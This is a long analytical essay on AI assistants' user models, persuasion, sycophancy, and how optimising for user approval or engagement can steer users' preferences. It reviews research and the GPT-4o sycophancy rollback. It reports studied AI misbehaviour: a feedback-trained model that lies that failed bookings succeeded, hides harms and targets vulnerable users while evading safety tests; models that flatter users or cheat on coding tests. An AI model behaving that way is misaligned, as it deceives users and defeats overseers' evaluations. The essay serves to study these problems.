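Emotions are harder to study than income because researchers rarely know what a writer felt. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes to sort about 400,000 short texts into six emotions and a neutral category. Many of the texts were Reddit comments, and a language model had written or rewritten the rest. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe matched the assigned label 81% of the time, compared with one time in seven for random guessing. The emotional tone of a text also remained detectable hundreds of words later. But the labels came from another Qwen model, so the result shows that two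 related models usually classify a text's emotion the same way. It doesn't show that either classification matches what the writer felt.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues traced inferences about emotion to particular regions of several models. They found that the representations fit appraisal theory, the view that people's emotions arise from how they evaluate their circumstances. A model can apply the same reasoning to a stranger, inferring that someone who has just lost her job is probably upset even if she shows no sign of distress.

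Sofroniew and colleagues examined a much more capable system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of activations for each emotion. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger, although the user still claimed to feel great. The activations reflected the danger the user was in rather than the user's stated mood.

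They also found one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking in a dialogue and another for the emotions of the other party. Both sets mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current words. The researchers looked for a pattern that continuously represented one character's mood but found no convincing one. The model seems to infer a user's mood from the earlier text when needed, so each conversation starts afresh unless the assistant stores notes. If it recorded in February that the woman was burned out, that note can affect its reply in June, whether or not she still is.

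### What she asks for and what she wants

An assistant that "responds to what the user wants" could be responding to several things. A stated request is what the user asks it to do. A momentary desire is what she feels drawn to now. An emotion, such as dread, affects her desires and involves a possibly mistaken judgement about her situation. A considered preference is what she would still want after learning the relevant facts and having time to think.

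| | In her case | Evidence available to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated request | An answer to "Should I just quit?" | Her words |
| Momentary desire | Not to go in on Monday | Her wording, and how she takes each reply |
| Emotion | Dread, exhaustion or both | Her wording, her voice if she speaks aloud, and how people in her position usually feel |
| Considered preference | Perhaps to leave, but only with another job to go to | Things she has said at calmer times, if it stored them |

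The assistant can observe only the request, which it has to interpret. "Should I just quit?" may be a question or a way of complaining. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what people mean more reliably than they act on it, so an assistant may recognize the complaint and still respond with a list of pros and cons.

AI systems have to infer the emotions and desires that users don't state. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that assistants keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about users' beliefs, goals and emotions, and stresses that the same behaviour can support several competing hypotheses. A curt message at midnight might come from someone who is furious with her manager, or from someone typing on a phone in bed.

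Considered preferences are the hardest to infer because little of the evidence for them appears in conversation. A reply that soothes her will probably get a warm response within seconds. If resigning turns out to be a mistake, she may discover it eight months later and never mention it to the assistant. Coming back every evening is also ambiguous, since people often return to things they wish they used less. A system that learns from her immediate reactions will therefore learn much more about her desires than about her considered preferences.

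### Whether a tool can have a user model

An assistant with no picture of its user would give bad answers. A ten-year-old and a cardiologist who ask how the heart works need different explanations, and an assistant that infers nothing about them has to write for an imaginary average reader who fits neither. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou note in *The Intercepted Self* that assistants' answers become more accurate and relevant as they get more information about the user's context. Several of Chen's participants wanted more of this tailoring. The man who got the dresses would have been happy with an answer based on the stereotype for men.

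Karnofsky's own tool also needed a user model, so by his standards having one can't disqualify a system.

The case against is that the same information shows which answer will move this particular person. Write u for the user model. An assistant could choose its reply by either of these rules:

`y* = argmax over y of P(she understands y | u)`

`y* = argmax over y of P(she comes back tomorrow | y, u)`

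An assistant that knows a user trusts her sister's judgement can use the sister's story to make a point about career changes clearer or to persuade her. The two replies may have the same wording.

So a user model doesn't give a system a motive to work against its user, and an assistant that follows the first rule can still be a tool. But a user model does make the user easier to manipulate. A company that wanted its route planner to exploit drivers' anxieties would first have to find out what made each driver anxious. An assistant that a user has confided in for months already has that information, and training on users' reactions can move it from the first rule towards the second without anyone deciding to do so.

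In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina argues that people use their emotions to judge whether an action fits their values, so a system that can recognise and alter emotions can interfere with that judgement and reduce a person's autonomy. Recognising emotions helps a manipulator choose what to try and then check whether it worked.

In Farina's account, which draws on Michael Klenk's work, manipulation wrongs people by keeping them from the reasons behind the influence, and carelessness can do this as well as malice. The account therefore applies even to an assistant that intends nothing. But it doesn't count all influence as manipulation. If a woman says she wants to take up running but hates to run alone, a friend may text her one morning to suggest a run. The friend has influenced her, but she knows what the friend is doing and why. This suggests a remedy, since an assistant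 that explained why it had brought up the user's sister would be acting more like the friend.

The argument concerns future systems that recognise emotions accurately, and Farina grants that current ones often fail outside the laboratory. It shows only that accurate systems could manipulate people. Experiments are needed to determine how much knowing about a person helps to influence them.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

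In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates on social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, including age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its side were about 81% higher than a human opponent's. Its advantage over people was not statistically significant without the facts, and the facts did not clearly help human opponents.

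*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversations made them more persuasive by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its replies with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

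The figures are closer than they look. An 81% rise in odds is a relative measure that gives little indication of how far anyone's opinion moved, and the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from roughly 26% to 161%. Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with human debaters, whereas the British experiments compared conversations that used personal information with ones that did not. The British experiments suggest that personalisation adds little to political persuasion, and they are the stronger evidence on this question because they tested it directly and with a much larger sample.

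Neither result transfers easily to the woman and her job. The models in these studies had a handful of facts about a stranger and a single conversation, while her assistant has months of material about what she fears and whom she admires. People in a political debate also expect someone to argue with them, whereas she has come for help. Nobody has yet run a trial that randomly assigns users the same assistant with or without months of their own history, then tracks what they decide.

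The British results also show that a system can persuade people effectively while knowing almost nothing about them. A reply full of plausible statistics is hard to check on the spot, and some of the statistics may be wrong. Removing the user model would not make them more accurate or easier to check.

### Flattering advice

An AI system can flatter a user while knowing very little about her, since it is usually enough to know which side of a quarrel she is on. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user had deceived or harmed someone.

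The team then ran preregistered experiments to test the effects of such endorsement. In one, they randomly assigned about 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or was more willing to question it. People who talked to the flattering version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

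Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, the flattery very probably caused these differences. But they measured what people said they intended to do right after one conversation. Some people may have apologised later anyway, and the experiment didn't measure the effects of a year of similar advice.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a possible mechanism for flattery inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The activation pattern for "loving" rose as the model was about to answer, whatever mood the user was in, and was strongest in the parts of replies that went along with doubtful claims. In one test, a user believed that her paintings predicted disasters. The model normally answered that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. When the researchers strengthened the loving pattern, the model told her to trust her gift and asked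 what she would love to paint next. Weakening the pattern made its answer blunter. In general, weakening it reduced flattery but made replies harsher.

Flattery is hard to remove because the same internal feature seems to contribute to both kindness and agreement. Someone who fears that her paintings come true needs a gentle answer that also tells her they don't. The unaltered model managed this fairly well, so a model can be kind while disagreeing.

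### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of the controlled experiments, which concerned loneliness and dependence. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day or any topic the participant liked.

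By the end of the study, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less with other people, but both changes were tiny, with coefficients of about 0.02 on scales of roughly four or five points. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The clearest link was with emotional dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are having a bad month may talk to the chatbot more.

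In the randomised comparisons, people who used either voice reported less dependence and less loneliness than people who typed, for the same amount of use. Dependence was lowest with the warm, expressive voice, which might have been expected to increase it. These advantages faded with heavy use. People who had personal conversations reported slightly more loneliness but less dependence than those who had open-ended ones.

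People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Because the voice itself affected how long people talked, adjusting these comparisons for time loses part of the benefit of random assignment. The developers also gave each voice its own instructions, so text and voice differed in more than sound. Automated classifiers rated the text version's replies as the most empathetic, which may be why its users disclosed more about themselves.

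For tool AI, the trial's main limitation is that no group used a chatbot that adapted less to its users, so it can't separate the effect of a user model from the effect of having something to talk to every day. Most participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes, and few were dependent on it at the start, so the results provide little evidence about someone who confides in an assistant for an hour every night.

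Other researchers have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) accept some evidence of short-term relief and better mood, but also review reports of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. They describe a loop in which developers optimise the model for the user's preferences, which shift towards what the model reinforces. They conclude that people should treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human relationships. Like Margaryan, they recommend a way of using these systems, which a lonely person may find hard to follow when the companionship is what helps.

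### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments use tasks that researchers have chosen, so they can't show how often problems arise in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might lead a user to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. One example is a user who asks what to send a partner and appears to send the assistant's message word for word.

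Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, where users depend most on an assistant's model of them. Because hundreds of millions of people use such systems, even a rare problem affects many of them.

Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This fits the experiments on flattery, and these ratings come from people with real problems. Some users who had apparently acted on what the assistant told them later expressed regret.

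The study measured only the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user believed beforehand or did afterwards. It also has no comparison group. People also send messages that friends wrote for them, and let relatives tell them what to think of an ex-husband. Unless we know how often that happens, it is hard to judge whether the assistant was a worse influence than the people these users would otherwise have turned to. Classifiers will also miss influence that builds up over many conversations, each harmless by itself.

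### Checking an answer that fits the person checking it

Suppose the woman's assistant tells her to stay in her job, and she wants to know whether its picture of her affected the advice. Reading the reply closely may not help. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" pattern in a coding test, the model cheated more often, but its writing often showed no sign of desperation. Asking the assistant to explain its advice is no more reliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer, as Chen and colleagues note.

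A user might check an assistant's answers for details she never supplied. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and gets only vegetarian suggestions. The assistant may have stored something about what that person eats. The same list wouldn't be evidence of this if the person had asked for vegetarian food. This check works well for restaurant suggestions but is harder to apply to career advice, where almost any emphasis could come from the user's question, her history or what the model says to everyone.

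Chen and colleagues had nineteen participants plan outfits, trips and exercise routines with a chatbot while a dashboard displayed its estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Participants could change an estimate and get a new answer. When one lowered his socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Nearly half found some form of bias, which would have been very hard to detect from a single reply.

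This is good evidence that people can check an adaptive system if they can see and change its estimates. But the participants were mostly students and researchers, and the dashboard covered four stable attributes that they already knew about themselves. Emotions and desires are less stable, and people may be less sure of them. If a display showed an 80% chance that the woman was afraid of change, she might not know whether to correct the estimate and might start to believe it.

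Displays of raw evidence seem to help less. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches what people do on their computers and decides when to offer help. Users could inspect the mouse and keyboard activity behind each decision. When one user read that the system had taken their behaviour as a sign of possible confusion, they asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" Users sometimes agreed with a decision but still couldn't tell how the system had reached it from the evidence they were shown.

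The assistant's manner can also discourage checking. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, audited six chatbots and found features that make them seem to understand, such as recalled details, affirming phrases and an animation that imitates someone typing. They worry that users will come to think the system knows how they feel, when it has only what they typed. One researcher carried out all 60 test conversations. The audit shows that these features are common, but it did not measure users' beliefs, so it does not show how much the features mislead them.

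Flattery undermines the check more directly. In Cheng's experiments, people approved of advice that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, and Anthropic's users gave high ratings to conversations that could have misled them. They were free to reject the answers but saw no reason to, because the answers agreed with what they already felt. Immediate approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, at least when it concerns the user's own conduct.

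Checks that happen later or involve someone else avoid some of this. The regrets in Anthropic's data show that people can notice a bad answer once they have lived with the results, though by then the message has gone to the partner. A friend who hears both sides of a quarrel can correct flattery before the message is sent. These checks also work much better for facts than for advice. A user who is told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii can check an airline's website. The woman can look up her notice period and her savings, but she can't look up what she would want after a month's rest.

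## When learning from users becomes steering them

Developers can use people's reactions to improve an assistant, by rewarding the replies users rated highly or releasing the version they kept coming back to. This would be ordinary learning if replies never changed what users wanted. But replies can change what users want, and one that makes a user easier to please may score better than one that doesn't.

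Steering means changing a user's beliefs, feelings or wants because the change raises the score a system is trained or selected on. That reason distinguishes steering from influence in general. A film may leave its audience wanting more films like it, but it has steered them only if a person or an automatic process chose it for that effect. Developers can end up steering users without building anything that plans to.

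### A taste that grows with exposure

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items in each of ten rounds. She clicks item A, a cooking video, with probability 0.5 however often she sees it. Item B is an episode of a gossip show. She clicks it with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9. If p_t is her click rate for B in round t, then

`p_(t+1) = min(0.9, p_t + 0.1)` if the recommender shows B, and

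`p_(t+1) = p_t` if it shows A.

A system that has these rates and maximises the next click shows A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. Her taste stays the same, so the system shows A in all ten rounds, for an expected total of 5.0 clicks.

A system that maximises the ten-round total does better by showing B every time:

`0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5`

No mixture of A and B beats this. The system loses a tenth of a click in the first round, makes up the loss by the third and gains from then on, while her interest in gossip more than doubles. A system would therefore gain by changing her taste only if it planned at least four rounds ahead.

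Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the general version. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her beliefs and emotions. Each action a changes both the state of the world, s, and the person, with probabilities

`T(s', θ' | s, θ, a)`

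They prove a theorem for simple cases in which one irreversible step replaces a person's preferences with different ones. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises its total reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. In the worked example, likewise, B earns 0.9 clicks a round in the long run and A earns 0.5, so B's total would eventually overtake A's even if B started much more slowly.

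The user in the example is unusually passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their tastes. In the model, recommendations stop directly affecting these people's opinions in the long run. But a user has to notice that her taste is drifting before she can resist, which is hard when it happens one episode at a time. Real viewers also get bored. The arithmetic shows what a system gains if exposure increases a taste, but not how often exposure has that effect.

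### Foresight from a product test

Now suppose that nobody builds the ten-round planner. A developer has two systems that both maximise the next click. One has the user's true click rates and shows A, while the other wrongly estimates B's click rate at 0.55 and shows B. The developer tests each on a thousand similar users for ten rounds and releases the one that gets more clicks. That is the inaccurate system, which averages 7.5 clicks per user to the accurate system's 5.0. With this many users, chance would almost never reverse the result.

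Both systems optimise only for the next click. The mistaken one won the developer's test because the test measured long-term results, and its error happened to produce the same behaviour as a long-term plan. Its estimate of the user's click rate for B started too high, but the real rate has reached 0.6 by the third showing, and the estimate is now below it. A company that tests hundreds of variants a year will probably come across such errors without looking for them.

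To apply Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a policy responds to its effects, suppose seeing B no longer makes the user like it more, so her click rate for B stays at 0.4.

| What counts as the system | Item shown if the taste grows | Item shown if the taste is fixed | Does the policy respond to its effect on taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate next-click system | A | A | No |
| Mistaken next-click system | B | B | No |
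| Ten-round planner | B | A | Yes |
| Both next-click systems and the developer's test | B | A | Yes |

In the last row, B gets only 4.0 clicks if the taste is fixed, so the developer releases the accurate system instead. An auditor who inspected only the released program would find no goal beyond the next click and no model of how tastes change. To discover the steering, she would also need to know which versions lost the test and what the test measured. A still wider boundary would include the managers who chose to count clicks over ten rounds. They could choose a different measure if they learned how this one was affecting users.

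### Hidden incentives in simulations

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this effect in experiments. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The researchers trained the learner only on the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then kept the same reward but added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many populations learned to cooperate, especially large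 ones with frequent replacement, because selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their current rewards.

Removing the selection step does not always solve the problem. The researchers also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and again counted only the current reward. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate right after cooperating, when rewards were higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

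Krueger and his co-authors then simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy, those that had undergone selection changed their readers more than equally accurate ones that had not. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so the result is evidence only that selection can increase drift, not that real readers' interests drift.

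They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits later from the changes it has made to its own copy. It worked well in the small tests but not in the recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift at first, but also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

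The worked example suggests another weakness if the accurate and mistaken systems trade users after every round. If the accurate system always shows A, the mistaken one still gets more clicks, 6.0 to 5.0, because only a system that shows B can benefit from a taste for B. If the accurate system updates its estimates as tastes change, it gets more clicks, 7.0 to 6.8, because it benefits from a taste that the mistaken system helped create. Swapping users then removes the mistaken system's advantage, but both users still end up with a click rate of 0.9 for gossip.

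### Language models trained on approval

Unlike a recommender, which picks from a list, a language model can write a different reply for each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training such a model on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

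In one setting, the model tried to book travel with software that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when they were told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit that this second setting is unrealistic, but it is the closest to the worked example because the reply earns a higher score by changing what the user does next.

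The experiments also varied the share of users who could be exploited. In therapy-like conversations, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Training connects these cues to the replies that earned high ratings, so the finished model does not have to predict anyone's rating.

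Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. In the 2% case, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to catch. In its private reasoning, the trained model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

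This is good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. The results do not show how many real users reward manipulation, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The training also optimized only one or two steps ahead. Attempts with up to ten steps were unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the results do not show what a capable long-term planner would learn.

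### How a small bias grows

Real raters seem to favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human ratings and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Even so, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training can turn a small bias into a large one. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to predict which replies people prefer and then trains the assistant to score well on those predictions. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the predicted reward, and let β be how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. When β is small,

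`change in average agreement ≈ β × Cov(g, r)`

The covariance is positive if replies that agree with the user receive higher rewards than replies that correct the user. When β is larger, ideal training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model originally agrees with mistaken users half the time, and agreement always receives 0.2 more reward than correction. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 55%, and β = 10 raises it to 88%, although the raters' bias is the same.

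If a model almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, training barely changes it. The model produces hardly any replies that agree with a mistaken user, so training has few to reinforce. This may protect answers to simple arithmetic questions, but it offers less protection to the woman who asks whether to leave her job, because a model could plausibly argue for either choice.

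Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level. Developers need to know which beliefs are false to set this penalty. They can check a date or a calculation, but nobody can look up whether a user who says "I think I should stay" is right.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

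In April 2025, OpenAI ran a test similar to the developer's in the worked example. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

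OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

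The decision to release the update was a second stage of selection. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

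OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it was an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. It also did not measure whether users' wants changed. The incident shows that a company selected a model for approval and got flattery, but it does not prove that the model steered users. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that flattering advice left people more convinced they had been right in a quarrel, which suggests that flattery can steer people. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' delusions. These reports are alarming, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether training on ratings caused it.

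OpenAI promised to let testers' judgements block a release even when the A/B results look good. This seems right, because only the testers had noticed the problem. It also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is riskier. In the worked example, the system learned to steer users because the developer measured results over ten rounds instead of one. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up if people tire of flattery, but a worse one if they come to depend on it.

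### Changing the horizon

Clickbait illustrates the case for longer planning horizons. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the service less tomorrow, so a system that maximises the next click will keep using such headlines, while one that plans further ahead will not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Gwern cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning as an example of an agent replacing a tool. The same kind of change can therefore reduce clickbait and increase the reward a system gets from steering its users.

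A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to produce results, including useful influence such as patiently teaching someone a difficult concept. It is also less reliable than it looks, because selection can favour long-term results even when each system considers only the next result.

A system that has to learn the click rates can change a user's tastes even without selection, and even if it has no incentive to change them. In the worked example, the next-click system didn't change the user's taste because it already had the rates. A real recommender would have to show B a few times to estimate how much she likes it. Showing B twice to measure her taste would raise her click rate to 0.6, and a system that detected this increase would then show B on every round and raise the rate to 0.9.

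### Penalising changes in preference

Developers could instead let a system plan ahead but penalise it for changing its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past choices to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then gave a recommender a higher reward if its choices also scored well by users' initial preferences and by the preferences users would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

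The table gives the results for simulated users, with higher numbers better in every column.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, and the system's users got recommendations that their earlier selves would have valued far more. A company paid by the click might not accept that trade. The short-sighted system also moved people away from both baselines, though less than the long-term system did without the penalty.

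These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed. When the researchers scored the same systems with preferences estimated from past choices, the penalised planner still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the estimates overstated the unpenalised planner's combined score, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that steering would be advantageous.

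Any penalty of this sort needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse which content the penalty discourages. In the worked example, a random recommender would show B about half the time, and after ten rounds the user's click rate for B would average about 0.84. Always showing B would bring her rate to about 0.9, which is 0.5 from her initial rate of 0.4 but only 0.06 from the random baseline. Always showing A would leave her rate at 0.4, which is 0.44 from the random baseline. A penalty on the distance would therefore discourage gossip (B) if measured from her initial rate, and cooking videos (A) if measured from the random baseline.

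Both baselines have some merit. People's tastes change all the time, so a system that held its user to her initial preferences would be influencing her too. But random recommendations are also an influence, and nobody gets them in practice. Finding a baseline for an assistant is even harder, since random replies would be useless. Without the assistant, the woman with the job might have talked to her sister, read a book about careers or told nobody, and each could have led her to want something different. Carroll and colleagues compare a system with one that does nothing, but they admit in their 2024 paper that "doing nothing" is difficult to define in practice.

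### Removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove a system's reason to change people's preferences, instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A path-specific objective scores an action by all its effects except those that pass through the delicate part. If Z stands for a user's preferences, the score of an action a is

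`U(a, Z_default)`

where Z_default is what her preferences would have been if the system had taken some default action. The system still uses her actual current preferences to make its choice, but it gets no credit for future changes that it causes.

In the worked example, only the user's taste carries over from one round to the next. Once the ten-round planner gets no credit for changing that taste, planning ahead has no advantage, and the planner shows A. This comes close to restoring what Karnofsky valued in a tool, since the system has no incentive to steer its user.

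But a planner can still influence the user after its motive to do so is removed. Farquhar and his co-authors give the example of an agent heading for an ice-cream cone while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, if a friend gets the user interested in gossip and her click rate for B reaches 0.6, the planner will show B and raise the rate to 0.9 as a side effect. This isn't steering by the definition above, but she ends up with the same taste as if the planner had steered her.

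The method therefore protects people only if influence does little harm when the system has no incentive to exert it. In the simulated news recommender, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Interests drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. Krueger and colleagues thought that removing an incentive to change preferences was often better than adding one to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. That is a fair reason to tolerate some side effects, but it does not cover changes that come from repeated exposure to gossip rather than from good arguments.

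Path-specific objectives also need a default action as a baseline. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure the effects they rely on, because a researcher would have to observe how someone responds to a reply while holding the preferences she would have had without it. Developers can calculate these effects in a simulator or estimate them with further assumptions, so the remedy depends on how well developers can model people.

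Developers would also have to use the corrected score when choosing which version to release. If a developer trained both next-click systems this way but still compared them by actual clicks over ten rounds, the mistaken one would score higher again. Farquhar and his co-authors avoided this in their recommender experiment by correcting the score they used to select among the systems.

### What users want to want

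The baseline problem reflects a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves. In the worked example, always showing A gets 5.0 clicks whichever self judges. Always showing B gets 4.0 if the user's initial taste applies to all ten rounds, 7.5 if each round is judged by her taste at the time, and 9.0 if her final taste applies throughout. Her initial self would therefore choose A, while her final self would choose B.

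Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling disagreements between a user's earlier and later preferences, and find that all of them either allow objectionable influence or forbid too much. Judging by final preferences rewards a system for turning Bob, an imaginary user, into a conspiracy theorist, because he will then enjoy conspiracy content. They note that ordinary RLHF resembles this, since people rate a reply after it has already influenced them. Judging by initial preferences can lock someone in. Charlie's therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought he started with, even after he might have begun to question them. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every self it could produce would prefer the result to inaction, which in Bob's case permits only inaction.

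Another option is to ask people which changes they would welcome. Someone may want to like opera, or want not to care about gossip. Carroll and colleagues' formal model can't directly represent these preferences about one's own preferences, which they count as a limitation. An extended version could score the change from one set of preferences to another. A system using it could introduce one user to gossip and keep it from another who had asked not to acquire the taste, even if both had the same click rates. No baseline can make that distinction, because it depends on what each user thinks about changing.

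Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a similar approach. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values, and argue that developers should govern how a system influences all of these over time. One of their conditions is that people endorse the changes on reflection. But the research they review shows why endorsement is difficult to measure. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate, so the wording of a question can help create the preference it asks about. Making a choice also changes people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. The woman who cannot decide about her job is in that position, so if her assistant asks whether she wants to become someone who takes risks, the question may influence her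 as much as any advice.

Long use can also change which influences a person endorses. After his conversion, Bob wants the system to keep showing him conspiracies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a related process "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become part of what its users want, so the system appears to be serving them. A user's wishes are better evidence if she recorded them before she began to rely on the system, but holding her to them may be unfair if she has since changed her mind for good reasons.

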